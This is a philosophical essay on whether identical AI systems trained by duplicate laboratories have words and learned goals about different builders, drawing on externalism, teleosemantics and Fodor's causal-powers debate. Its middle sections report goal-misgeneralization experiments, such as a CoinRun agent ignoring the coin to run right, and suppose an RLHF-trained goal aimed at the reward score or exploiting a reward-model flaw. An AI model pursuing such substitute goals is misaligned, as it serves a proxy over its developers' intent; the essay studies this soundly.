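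The bank can show her the network's roughly 150,000 connections, but examining them won't answer her question. Cappelen and Dever compare the problem to finding out why a coin is valuable. Studying its atoms would not help, because its value depends on how people use it. In SmartCredit's case, engineers trained the network on old credit cases, adjusting it until its scores came close to those human assessors had given. With different training data, the same initial network could have learned to evaluate people's political affiliation.

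Existing externalist theories often rely on facts about humans. On such a theory, a visual experience might represent a snake partly because spotting snakes helped our ancestors survive, but SmartCredit has no ancestors. Cappelen and Dever propose "anthropocentric abstraction", which keeps the general pattern of such a theory and removes the parts that apply only to humans. Mandelkern and Linzen think this may be unnecessary, since the standard theories already seem to fit language models fairly well.

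Cappelen and Dever's principle for names, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote, is that a system can denote the object that is the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. The principle does not mention intentions. Koch adapts a similar theory by the philosopher Gareth Evans and suggests that the information a model associates with a name is roughly data about which words occur around that name.

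On this principle, A1's word "Larkfield" refers to B1's laboratory if that laboratory is the main source of what A1 learned in connection with the name. B2's laboratory is not a source of any of it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that many people can share a name. Millions of people are called Muhammad, so the name may have no dominant source. Or its dominant source may be a famous boxer, and then a model that told some other Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. "Larkfield" would have the same problem if most uses of the name in A1's training text were about a village. A defender could apply the principle to the name as it occurs in a particular context, and the clusters in BERT suggest that models separate such uses.

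Their deeper objection is that most effects do not represent their causes. A footprint's dominant causal source is the person who left it, but the footprint isn't a name for that person. So a causal theory also has to explain what makes an internal state a representation, perhaps by appealing to the function that training gave it.

### The speaker behind "my"

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object that the argument from history applies to only a few kinds of expression. It works best for names and for terms like "water", but they doubt that the history of "democracy" or "love" leads back to any object or event in the world. Indexicals are also difficult, because they need a speaker in some situation. When a model outputs "here" or "us", it is unclear what place "here" picks out or whom "us" includes besides the model.

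Baggio and Murphy doubt whether even the names in a model's text refer, because they think that people, not words, refer to things. They suggest that a model's text can be *about* electrons, in that it has the same subject matter as a person's text would, without the model or its words referring to electrons.

Their point about indexicals matters for the two AIs because "my" is an indexical. For human speakers, the reference of names is more disputed than that of "my creators", but for language models "my creators" may be the harder case, because a name has a history in the training text, while "my" needs a speaker. Koch's argument can't simply be extended to "my". If training preserved the referent of "my creators", A1's phrase would refer to the creators of whoever wrote it in the training text. A1 would instead have to acquire Kaplan's rule that "my" picks out the speaker. Søgaard (2025),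 in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, says it is an open empirical question whether a model can learn the special role of such expressions from data about which words occur together.

If A1 has learned the rule, we still need to know what the speaker is. There are at least three candidates:

- **The running system.** B1 built A1, so "my creators" refers to B1.
- **A character.** Baggio and Murphy suggest that the members of our linguistic community might be the characters that models play, and not the models themselves. If B1 trained A1 to play a particular assistant, B1 created that character, at least on A1's side.
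- **The program in the abstract.** Cappelen and Dever distinguish an AI system's physical implementation from its mathematical structure, which has no location. A1 and A2 have the same structure. If "my" picked out that structure, "my creators" would refer to both teams for both AIs, or to nobody if people can't create mathematical objects.

So the phrase refers to B1 alone only if the speaker exists on A1's side and not on A2's. The running system is the most natural candidate for the speaker, since it produces the words.

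### The chain behind a builder's name

If a model's words can refer through their history, we can trace the name "Larkfield" from B1's founders to A1's output. The text is identical on both sides.

| Link | What happens on A1's side | How A2's history differs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | People write about Larkfield, meaning B1's laboratory | Different people write the same words about B2's laboratory |
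| Pretraining | A1's weights change as it learns to predict that text | The same changes occur, but B2's text causes them |
| Fine-tuning | B1's staff write sample answers such as "Larkfield built me" and reward similar ones | B2's staff do the same, meaning their own laboratory |
| System prompt | B1's staff place instructions before each conversation, naming Larkfield as the developer | B2's staff write the same instructions about their own laboratory |
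| Output | A1 produces the word "Larkfield" | A2 performs the same computation on a different machine |

People use the name at three of these links: when they write the pretraining text, prepare the fine-tuning examples and write the system prompt. At each link, B1's staff and neighbours refer to one laboratory and their counterparts to the other. The computations in pretraining and output differ between the two sides only in what caused them and where they occur.

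A model's chain doesn't always need all of these links. If the laboratory is new, the pretraining text might never mention it, and the name would first reach A1 during fine-tuning. If the name appears only in the system prompt, A1's weights contain nothing about Larkfield. Koch thinks a chatbot could inherit a name's reference from something a user writes, but only for that conversation. The same would presumably be true of a name in a system prompt, although the staff could supply it again each time.

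Some philosophers think the fine-tuning link is essential. Søgaard reports that Patrick Butlin holds that language models can acquire reference through human feedback, as do Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière. A chatbot's words may therefore refer even if those of the model it came from do not. On their view the chain might begin later, but it would still lead from A1 to B1 and from A2 to B2, because each team provides the feedback for its own AI.

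### Identical models with different histories

Søgaard considers cases much like that of A1 and A2, but he treats them as a problem for externalism. In one, two companies fine-tune copies of the same model, one to make it non-sexist and the other to make it socialist, but the copies end up identical. Would the same output from the two mean different things? In another, a model is already so good at dialogue that fine-tuning changes nothing. If only fine-tuned chatbots understand language, the fine-tuned copy understands it and the original doesn't, although their weights are the same. If people then copied both files and shared them online, only some of these identical files would understand language, which Søgaard finds absurd.

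The objection is stronger against claims about understanding than against claims about reference. Understanding seems to be largely an ability, and it is odd to say that two identical systems differ in their abilities. Referring to B1 rather than B2 is not an extra ability. For example, two people in identical burger bars can think about different tables without either being better at thinking.

The two companies' models also have less room to differ than A1 and A2 do. They share their pretraining, so nearly all of their words have the same history. The clearest exception would be a name that each company introduced during fine-tuning for something of its own. Søgaard holds that internal structure more naturally fixes the reference of colour words, while chains of communication more naturally fix the reference of names, so his view of "Larkfield" is close to the externalist's.

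Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a similar case, in which a community speaks English*, a language with the syntax of English but very different meanings. A model trained on English* text would plausibly learn the same weights and produce the same outputs as one trained on English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use this example against Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who argue that a model's outputs have derived meaning partly because training makes them sensitive to whether text is intelligible. The example is persuasive against the idea that weights alone could fix what words mean, but externalists already reject that idea. They can say, as they do about A1 and A2, that each model's words have the meanings they had in its own training text.

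Søgaard also worries that history makes reference too easy. If a causal connection to text were enough, words would refer even when they came from a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops. Koch's version of the argument can exclude that model because it hasn't learned to use words as people do, but Koch doesn't specify exactly how much a model has to learn. A1 and A2 have learned exactly the same amount, so this uncertainty gives no reason to treat them differently.

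### When a model names the wrong developer

Suppose a rival company, Brightwell, also makes a chatbot, and A1's training text includes thousands of that chatbot's conversations. When a user asks A1 who made it, A1 answers, "My creators are the engineers at Brightwell." Is this a false statement about B1, or does "my creators" now refer to Brightwell's engineers?

Luke's case supports the first answer. He is badly wrong about Peano, but his word still refers to Peano. Similarly, "my creators" refers to whoever built the speaker, whatever information the speaker has about them. "Brightwell" refers to the rival company through its own chain. The sentence therefore falsely identifies B1 with Brightwell's engineers. If "my creators" referred to Brightwell's engineers, the sentence would be true, and A1 would not have named the wrong developer.

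There is an exception if A1 is only reciting one of the conversations. If "my" in that passage refers to Brightwell's chatbot, "my creators" may refer to that chatbot's creators. Similarly, an actor who says "my father, the king" on stage isn't making a mistake about his own father. This reading is less plausible when A1 answers a new question and otherwise describes its own situation correctly.

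A model's internal representation could also be about something other than what its words refer to. Suppose A1 has stored information that it uses whenever a question concerns its developer, and nearly all of it comes from text about Brightwell, including the company's address and the names of its staff. By Cappelen and Dever's principle, this information might denote Brightwell even though "my creators" refers to B1. Kripke made a related distinction for people, between what a speaker's words refer to and what the speaker has in mind. Mandelkern and Linzen defend only the claim that a model's *words* refer, as does Koch, so their arguments would not settle which team such a representation is about.

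Follow-up questions would give better evidence about these possibilities than counting how often a model names the wrong developer, which would not distinguish them because the output could be the same in each. If A1 names Brightwell but otherwise describes B1's staff and laboratory correctly, it has probably attached the wrong name to information about B1. If it also gives Brightwell's address and staff, its stored information more likely comes from Brightwell.

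A2 would give the same answers, including the wrong one. But A2's word "Brightwell" would refer to the duplicate company in its own region, so the two AIs would produce the same false sentence about different teams.

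## What training history can make a learned goal be about

If A1 has a goal, the goal may not involve any words. Training could give A1 an internal state that steers it toward answers B1 likes, even if A1 had never encountered the name "Larkfield". We then couldn't use the history of that name to determine whom the goal concerns. We need a theory of how internal states come to be about things, and philosophers have mostly developed such theories for animals and people.

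### From causes to functions

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. On this theory, the resulting state represents cats or crumpled paper, so the person has made no mistake. Fodor named this the disjunction problem. The encyclopedia's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* has a more extreme example, in which a blow to the head produces the state that normally represents dogs. A causal theory has to separate the causes that determine content from all the others.

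Teleosemantics is a family of theories that explain what a state represents by appealing to functions. A thing's function, in this sense, is the effect that explains why selection kept things of that type. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but we have hearts because they pump. A damaged heart still has the function of pumping, and a state can likewise have the function of representing cats even if it sometimes fails to. Since functions depend on the past, defenders of teleosemantics tend to accept that physical duplicates can differ in what their states refer to. Many also hold that learning, as well as evolution, can supply functions.

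The American philosopher Fred Dretske developed a version that fits AI training well. He began with indication, in which one thing indicates another if, under local conditions, the first never occurs without the second. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as only people ring doorbells, but not if squirrels start ringing them too. Indication leaves no room for error, so Dretske added a function. A state represents something if, through learning, it came to control behaviour because it indicated that thing.

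Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever while a light is on. Some state in its brain already occurs whenever the light is on. Conditioning connects this state to the pressing because the state occurs with the light. From then on, the state has the function of indicating the light. If a drug later produces the same state in the dark, the rat's brain misrepresents its surroundings.

Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argued that Dretske's combination of correlation and function does not yield representation, although he thought it pointed toward a better theory. One difficulty is that during learning, the state must never occur without the thing it indicates, and few real signals are that reliable. Ruth Millikan, another founder of teleosemantics, requires only that a state has matched the world often enough to benefit the systems that used it.

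A goal is more like a desire than a signal, because it concerns what is to happen rather than what is already the case. David Papineau's theory of desire applies most directly here. He holds that a desire is for the effect that past selection favoured it for producing. The desire for food is about getting food because desires of that type survived by leading people to get food.

### Training as recruitment

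Many developers fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) describe in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and human workers rank the answers by standards such as honesty and helpfulness. The developers use these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict how people would rank any answer. They then adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers high scores.

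Dretske's idea maps onto this procedure as follows. Call the state inside A1 that becomes its goal G.

1. After pretraining, A1 has many internal states that vary with features of text. G happens to be active when a possible answer is of a kind that B1's workers like.
2. At first, G has little influence on which answer A1 gives.
3. Answers that G has influenced score better than others.
4. The training algorithm changes A1's weights in whatever direction makes high-scoring answers likelier, and this increases G's influence.
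5. After many rounds, G steers A1's answers, and it does so because of what it went along with during training.

One might object that training is not selection, because it adjusts a single network a little at a time, while evolution selects among rival organisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have not agreed on how widely to define the processes that supply functions. But Nicholas Shea counts learning from feedback among them. Coelho Mollo and Millière follow him, as do Landau and Keren (2026) in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, who think a theory based on evolution would otherwise be hard to apply to language models.

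Coelho Mollo and Millière use this framework to argue that the internal states of some language models are about the world. To be about something, a state needs a causal connection to it, which the human-written training text provides, and a history that sets a standard of success. Pretraining sets only a standard for predicting text, but RLHF adds one that depends on the world, because workers reward true answers. This gives the model the function of producing true statements, so it fails to perform that function when it produces a false one.

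They do not claim that such models understand anything or have minds, so applying their account to goals goes further than they do. Their account also has a weakness that matters for goals. Workers reward answers they *believe* to be true, so when they share a mistaken belief, training favours the false answer. It is therefore unclear why the function should be producing true statements rather than statements the workers accept.

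### Two selection histories

For the two AIs, the argument from training history runs:

1. G influences A1's answers because earlier answers that it influenced scored well.
2. Those answers scored well because B1's workers had preferred answers like them.
3. G's counterpart in A2 owes its influence to B2's workers, and neither team had any effect on the other's AI.
4. If a goal's content depends on its selection history, and the particular people in that history enter into the content, then G is about B1 and its counterpart is about B2.

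The two goals would then differ in wide content, although A1 and A2 are the same inside.

This argument assumes that the relevant history is training, but there are alternatives. Discussing how an AI could apply a property to an object, Cappelen and Dever list three possible sources of an AI's functions, without choosing among them: its designers' intentions, whatever counts as survival for the AI, and the needs of the people and the AI taken together as one system. If B1 designed A1 to serve B1, the designers' intentions would also make the goals differ. Survival might not make A1's goal about people at all, since A1's survival could depend on a power supply and on somebody's willingness to pay for it.

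The argument is weakest at step 4, which assumes that the goal's content includes particular people. Functions are usually general. A frog snaps at small dark things that move, and philosophers dispute whether the state behind this behaviour represents flies, food or just small dark moving things. But none of them thinks it represents the particular flies that the frog's ancestors ate, even though those flies explain why the frog has the state. Similarly, B1 could explain why A1 has G while G is about human approval in general. A1 and A2 would then have goals with different histories but the same content.

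A goal built from parts could avoid this problem. Papineau assigns content to a desire as a whole, based on what desires of that type have done before, which makes new desires hard to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of wanting to dance around a magnolia tree while wearing carrots for horns. Presumably nobody has ever wanted this, so the desire has no record of success. The natural solution is that it gets its content from its parts, which do have histories. A1's goal might similarly combine a part that means something like "help" with a part that stands for a particular group, such as the stored information that A1 connects with the name "Larkfield". If that information refers to B1 because B1 is its source, the goal is about B1 too. A part that works like "my" would also make the goal about B1.

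A1's selection history alone probably does not make its goal about B1. To be about B1, the goal needs a part that picks out individuals, and whether A1 has one depends on what training produced.

### Raters, a reward model and a number

Even if particular things can enter into a goal's content, B1 is only one of the things in the history of G. Dretske raised this kind of problem with an example from biology. Certain ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them toward magnetic north. In their habitat, this takes them down to sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them upward to their death. In that case, the bacteria's magnets have misrepresented if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Both descriptions of their function explain why the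 bacteria have magnets.

The chain behind A1's goal has more links, and the goal could be about any of them:

| What the goal is about | For A1 | For A2 |
|---|---|---|
| The builders' interests | B1's interests | B2's interests |
| The approval of the people who rank answers | Approval by B1's workers | Approval by B2's workers |
| The reward model's score | The score from the network in B1's laboratory | The score from the network in B2's laboratory |
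| A high number in memory | A number in B1's computer, or high numbers anywhere | A number in B2's computer, or high numbers anywhere |

Only the first two rows are about people. But A1's and A2's goals could differ in content even in the last two, because the teams have separate computers. So a difference in content would not show that either AI cares about its builders.

Dretske answered his own problem by arguing that a creature represents a distant thing, rather than the signals that lead to it, only if it can keep learning new ways to detect that thing. Suppose B1 first gave feedback as typed rankings and later as spoken comments, and training connected the same state G to both. G would then more plausibly be about approval than about typed rankings. Barry Loewer objected that a creature stops learning when it dies, which completes the list of signals it has used. G could be about that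 whole list instead of approval. The objection seems even stronger for an AI whose developers stop changing its weights on a certain date.

Karen Neander proposed a different test for what a perceptual state represents. A visual system responds to the light reflected from an object as a means of responding to the object, and not vice versa, so its state represents the object. This test helps determine what A1 detects. If A1 responds to certain phrases as a means of responding to B1's wishes, the state those phrases produce could be about the wishes.

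It helps less with what A1 aims at, because of the order of steps in RLHF. The workers rank answers first, and the reward model learns from the rankings. When B1 then optimises A1, the reward model scores the answers, and the workers never see most of them. G therefore gained its influence by raising the score from a network that predicts what would please the workers, not by actually pleasing anyone. If the reward model had a flaw that G happened to exploit, training would still have strengthened G. Taken literally, Papineau's formula makes A1's goal about the score.

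A defender of a less mechanical goal can reply with one of Neander's examples. A gene changed the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin. The antelope could then take up more oxygen and so live on higher ground with better pasture, which helped it survive and reproduce. Selection favoured the gene for all these effects. Yet every useful trait of an antelope helps it reproduce, so reproduction doesn't distinguish this gene's function from an eye's. Likewise, every state that training strengthened helped raise the score, and G's particular contribution may have been to make answers clear or useful. But this reply moves the goal from the score to the quality of the answers, not to B1.

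Millikan's theory seems more favourable to B1. She asks what had to be true of the world on past occasions for the use of a state to succeed. A1 scored highly partly because its answers matched B1's preferences. Critics say this method includes too much in a state's content. The frog also needed oxygen and gravity to benefit from snapping, but its state doesn't represent food in the presence of oxygen and gravity. Millikan answers that the content includes only conditions that normally vary with the state, not constant background conditions.

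Millikan's answer creates a problem for the two AIs. A1's builders were B1 throughout its training, while its answers varied in whether they were of the kind B1 liked. Her rule therefore seems to leave the builders' identity out of the content of A1's goal, as it leaves out gravity, because both were constant.

### These people, or people like these

During A1's training, the members of B1 were also the people with certain names and habits and the people who supplied the reward. Fodor argued that selection cannot distinguish features that always occur together. If every small dark moving thing around a frog is a fly, and every fly there is small, dark and moving, then snapping at flies is as useful as snapping at small dark moving things, and nothing in the frog's past determines which of the two it represents.

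The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. A heart always thumps when it pumps, but only the pumping kept the animal alive. This reply works for some of A1's possible goals. If everyone in B1 wears glasses, G still isn't about pleasing people with glasses, because the glasses made no difference to any ranking.

Every score would have been the same if exact copies of B1's workers had done the ranking, because B2's members would have ranked every answer exactly as B1's did. The training history can still explain why G is about B1 and not B2, since only B1 had any part in training A1. But "B1" and "anyone like B1" fit that history equally well, because B1 is an example of people like B1, so the history can't explain why G is about B1 in particular.

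Learning can sometimes attach a creature to an individual. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, usually its mother, and afterwards follows her and not other geese. B1 could try something similar by letting outsiders sometimes send A1 requests during training, and scoring A1 well only when it put B1's requests first. A1 might learn to recognise B1 by a password. By Neander's test, A1 would respond to the password as a means of responding to B1, so we would have some reason to say that G is about B1 and not about passwords.

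But B2 would have the same password, so if B2's members took over B1's desks, A1 would obey them. An externalist could call this a mistake, like Oscar calling a glass of XYZ "water". An opponent could say that A1 was correctly serving people who met its conditions. A1's training contains no case that would decide between these views, since no duplicate of B1 ever sent it a request.

### The agent that ran past the coin

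Machine-learning researchers have tested a simpler case in which training did not settle what the goal was. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained small networks to play CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

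In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than what its developers rewarded. In the coin example, the reward was correct, since only the coin ever earned points. But two possible goals, getting the coin and going right, had earned the same points in training.

How often such an agent gets the coin is weak evidence of whether the coin is its goal. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. When the coin was placed randomly, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small advantage may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and it kept moving to the right after passing it.

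"Going right" is also only one description of what the agent had learned, which might have been to head for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. However, the same system had a second component, a critic, that estimated future reward. Its estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and seeing a coin made no clear difference to them. If two parts of one system can learn different substitutes for the coin, "What is A1's goal about?" may not have a single answer either.

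In another experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had not determined whether the agent would follow colour or shape, so the choice depended on the network's own tendencies.

More varied training can settle such questions. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of a level learned to get coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near one corner of a maze, the agents kept relying on the location until the region with the cheese was quite large.

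B1 could use the same method to separate itself from the source of the reward, by sometimes having other people supply it. No such variation could separate B1 from B2. An agent can see that a coin has moved, but A1 couldn't see that B2 had replaced B1. The mathematics that Langosco and colleagues use to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour makes the difficulty plain:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

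The probability of a goal, given an agent's behaviour, is proportional to the goal's prior probability times how well it predicts that behaviour. "Help B1" and "help people exactly like B1" predict the same behaviour in every situation A1 met in training, so A1's behaviour there would not change their relative probability, however long training lasted. An explicit choice between B1 and a team that A1 knew to be B1's duplicate might distinguish the two goals, but A1 never faced one.

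The agents in these experiments were small networks that learned a game from scratch. A language model trains on a lot of text about particular people before anyone rewards it, so it may have representations of individuals that a CoinRun agent lacked. The experiments are good evidence that a correct reward can fail to determine which goal an agent learns, but weak evidence about which goal a language model would learn in that situation.

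### Looking for goals inside a model

Researchers have also begun to look for goals in a language model's internal states. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B move through text grids toward a goal square. They trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The best probe identified up to about 76% of the squares correctly, and its estimate of the goal's position was less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids.

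On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best available on the reconstructed map. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Many of the model's failures may therefore have come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

It is less certain that the model uses what the probes read. When Arghal and colleagues altered activity in a single layer, the model's moves did not change. The moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Landau and Keren argue that a correlation between an internal state and some feature of the world cannot alone determine what the state represents. We also have to know which other parts of the system use the state, and for what.

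The model also tended to collect keys, even when they didn't help it reach the goal in its instructions. When a grid contained a key but no door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from its training data that keys bring progress in games. Langosco and colleagues saw similar behavior in an agent that earned points only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in its training, and when they later became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all, although half were useless. A1 might likewise have picked up some of its aims from text about other people, and B1's rewards might not have removed them.

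A probe could help decide which link in the chain A1's goal is about. If G drew on the stored information about Larkfield, that would be evidence that the goal is about people, and if it drew only on an estimate of the reward, that would be evidence against it. But a probe can't show whether those people are B1 or B2, because A1 and A2 have the same internal activity and every probe gives the same reading on both. Only their histories can reveal any difference in whom their goals are about.

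Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is an objective fact for such methods to find. They criticise defining a system as directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal. A mouse that always heads for the cheese in a maze seems to want cheese, but we can also ask whether it wants this piece or any piece, whether it would run after a replacement, and whether it would still come if it could only eat the cheese later. We can always make the description of a goal more specific, and they see no general way to decide how specific it should be. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows how well a way of modelling the system fits it, not a property of the system itself.

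The question about the cheese also arises for B1. If Rajcic and Søgaard are right, there may be no fact about whether A1's goal is to help these people or people like them. Their argument is strongest when the competing descriptions predict the same behaviour, as these do throughout A1's training, and weaker when an experiment can distinguish them, as moving the coin did.

Rajcic and Søgaard's own experiment on goals inside networks is less persuasive. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks do not directly encode goals, though they acknowledge that the classifiers may have been at fault. If a network trained on one task does badly on the other, running it on both would show which it had learned, so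 its weights must contain the information that the classifiers missed. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in suitable settings.

They add an argument that an externalist would welcome. A mouse might learn to search for cheese while registering only that it is after something yellow, so its surroundings partly define its goal. Similarly, A1 might register only a style of writing and still have a goal that is about B1. But if goals are only descriptions that help us predict a system, it matters who is predicting. B1's staff would find it useful to say that A1 aims to help them, and B2's staff would find it useful to say that A2 aims to help them. The goals would then seem to differ because two groups described them, even if training history had not made either goal about a particular group.

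## Whether a difference in reference changes what the AI does

Suppose A1's goal is about B1 and A2's is about B2. Someone watching both laboratories could not detect this difference, because the two AIs would produce the same words at every step. Jerry Fodor argued from cases like this that wide content cannot explain behaviour, because it can differ while everything inside the agent stays the same.

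### The dime and the biceps

In his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*, Fodor calls every particle in the universe an H-particle while his dime is heads up and a T-particle while it is tails up. Turning the dime over changes every particle from one kind to the other, but this makes no difference to what a particle can cause, so Fodor thought a physics that used the distinction would be mad. Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, explains how Fodor extended the point to minds. He argued that Oscar's thoughts and his twin's have the same effects in the same circumstances, so a science of the mind should treat them as thoughts of one kind.

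Wilson (1992), in *Individualism, Causal Powers, and Explanation*, sets out the argument in steps, which come to roughly this:

1. Sciences sort things into kinds by their causal powers, meaning what those things can bring about.
2. A thing's causal powers depend only on its internal physical structure.
3. Duplicates have the same internal structure, so their mental states have the same causal powers.
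4. A scientific psychology should therefore put duplicates' mental states in the same kinds and ignore wide content.

*Content and Context* (Baker 1994) quotes Fodor's test for sameness of causal powers, which uses biceps as an example. Two people's biceps have the same powers if, in any situation, each person can lift whatever the other can. It doesn't matter that only one of them is standing next to a piano.

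A1 and A2 pass this test. Each computes its output as

output = f(weights, inputs)

where f is the program and the inputs include any random numbers that the program uses to choose between likely words. Both AIs have the same program, weights and inputs, and no term in the formula stands for B1 or B2. Suppose each team asks how to repair a cooling pump, and each AI weighs a new seal against a new pump and recommends the seal. An interpreter may say that A1 wanted to save B1 money and A2 wanted to save B2 money, but the two computations don't diverge anywhere. Egan, in *In Defense of Narrow Mindedness*, defends a similar view of computational theories of the mind, on which what we say a state is about plays no part in determining which state it is.

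An externalist may object that the AIs do behave differently, since A1 helps B1 and A2 helps B2. Fodor considered this objection for the human twins and replied that if their behaviour differs, the brain states that produce it must differ too, which is absurd. Egan thinks both the objection and the reply are mistaken. She imagines two answering machines of the same design. One, for the singles market, greets callers with "I love you." The other belongs to the Isle of View Hotel and greets them with the hotel's name, which sounds identical. We can say the machines produce different messages without supposing that their circuits differ, because the setting accounts for the difference. By the same reasoning, "A1 helped B1" and "A2 helped B2" can describe different deeds even if nothing inside the AIs differs.

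In 1991 Fodor added another test, that a difference between two states is a difference in causal power only if its connection with their effects is not a conceptual truth. We have to discover whether thinking about topology gives people headaches. But it is a conceptual truth that thoughts about water lead people to drill for water, while thoughts about XYZ lead them to drill for XYZ. It seems to be equally a conceptual truth that a goal about B1 leads to attempts to help B1.

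Baker's counterexample is set on a quiz show. In English, "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. In another community, the word that sounds like "jade" covers only jadeite. Two duplicate contestants, one from each community, look at a piece of nephrite and answer, "The stone is jade." The English speaker wins a prize and the other contestant doesn't. Their beliefs differ in wide content, and it is not a conceptual truth that a belief about jade wins prizes. *Causal powers and conceptual connections* (1992) argues that Fodor also interprets his test inconsistently, and that no consistent interpretation gives the result he wanted.

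Baker's quiz show contestants get different verdicts because their communities differ, and they stop being duplicates when one hears applause and the other hears groans. The two laboratories have no counterpart to this, since B1 and B2 would judge every answer alike. An auditor with a map of both regions could record that A1's word "Larkfield" names one laboratory and A2's names another, but she would have to look up each AI's history. If she then told each AI where its laboratory was, their inputs would no longer match.

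### What surroundings and history explain

Fodor also accused externalists of needing "crazy causal mechanisms". If the liquid in the lakes makes Oscar's mind differ from his twin's without making his body differ, it seems to act on his mind from a distance. Burge replied that "causation is local", but that facts about a person's surroundings can help determine what kind of state the person is in. Egan adds that many sciences classify things this way. Geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rock by origin. If animals exactly like pterodactyls evolved from different ancestors, biologists would count them as a new species.

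Fodor himself accepted that being a planet is a causal power, even though one of two molecularly identical rocks could be a planet and the other not. Baker points out that this contradicts step 2, since the rocks would then differ in causal powers without differing inside. According to Wilson, the argument uses "causal powers" in two senses. Step 1 needs a broad sense that includes powers a thing owes to its surroundings, while step 2 needs a narrow sense that excludes them.

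These replies are strong objections to Fodor's claim that a science of the mind *must* ignore wide content, but they don't affect the narrower claim that matters for A1 and A2, that the same program with the same weights and inputs gives the same output.

Wilson's discussion of the Hiroshima bombing victims helps show what history can add. Being a victim depends on a past event, and it helps explain why many victims developed cancer. A defender of Fodor can answer that damaged cells explain which of them fell ill, so a doctor who could examine the cells would no longer need the history. Similarly, knowing how B1 trained A1 helps a visitor predict A1's answers until the visitor can run the program. But learning that B1 rather than B2 trained A1 would never improve the predictions, because the two teams trained their AIs in the same way.

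Egan reports a similar example from Brian Loar. Suppose we find a diary with the entry "No swimming today; the water is too rough." We can explain why the writer stayed on the beach without knowing whether she lived on Earth or Twin Earth. Likewise, if we found a log in which one of the AIs gave its reasons for recommending a seal, we could follow the reasoning without knowing which laboratory the log came from.

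Surroundings matter more when we ask why an action succeeded. Burge's main example is David Marr's theory of vision. The eye receives flat images, and many solid shapes could produce the same image. On Marr's theory, the visual system narrows down the possible shapes by making general assumptions about the world, such as that moving objects are usually rigid. Shimon Ullman proved that three views of four points that are on a rigid object and not all in one plane are enough to determine its structure. To explain why people usually see shapes correctly, we have to mention that most things around them are rigid. Egan disputes Burge's claim that Marr's theory depends on what visual states are about. But even if Burge is right, the theory would give the same account of how each AI interprets its camera images, because both laboratories are full of rigid objects.

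Lalor (1997) argues in *It Is What You Think* that a person's causal powers depend partly on their surroundings. In Lalor's example, Thrifty Theo wants briquets for his grill. He couldn't recognise a briquet and doesn't know that briquets are compressed coal dust, but he finds a dealer in the yellow pages and buys some. In a community that used "briquets" for something else, he would have come home with that instead. Theo's behaviour follows a pattern of getting him briquets, whatever movements that takes, and the pattern depends partly on the dealer and the phone book.

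An AI that can send messages is in much the same position as Theo. When A1 writes "Send the repair plan to Larkfield", a directory on B1's network supplies the address and the plan goes to B1. When A2 writes the same sentence, the plan goes to B2. Lalor would count this as a difference in what the AIs can do, and Fodor as a difference in the networks around them. For B1's purposes, the directory entry matters more than the history of the name, because if someone changed the entry, the plan would go elsewhere even though A1's word still referred to B1's laboratory.

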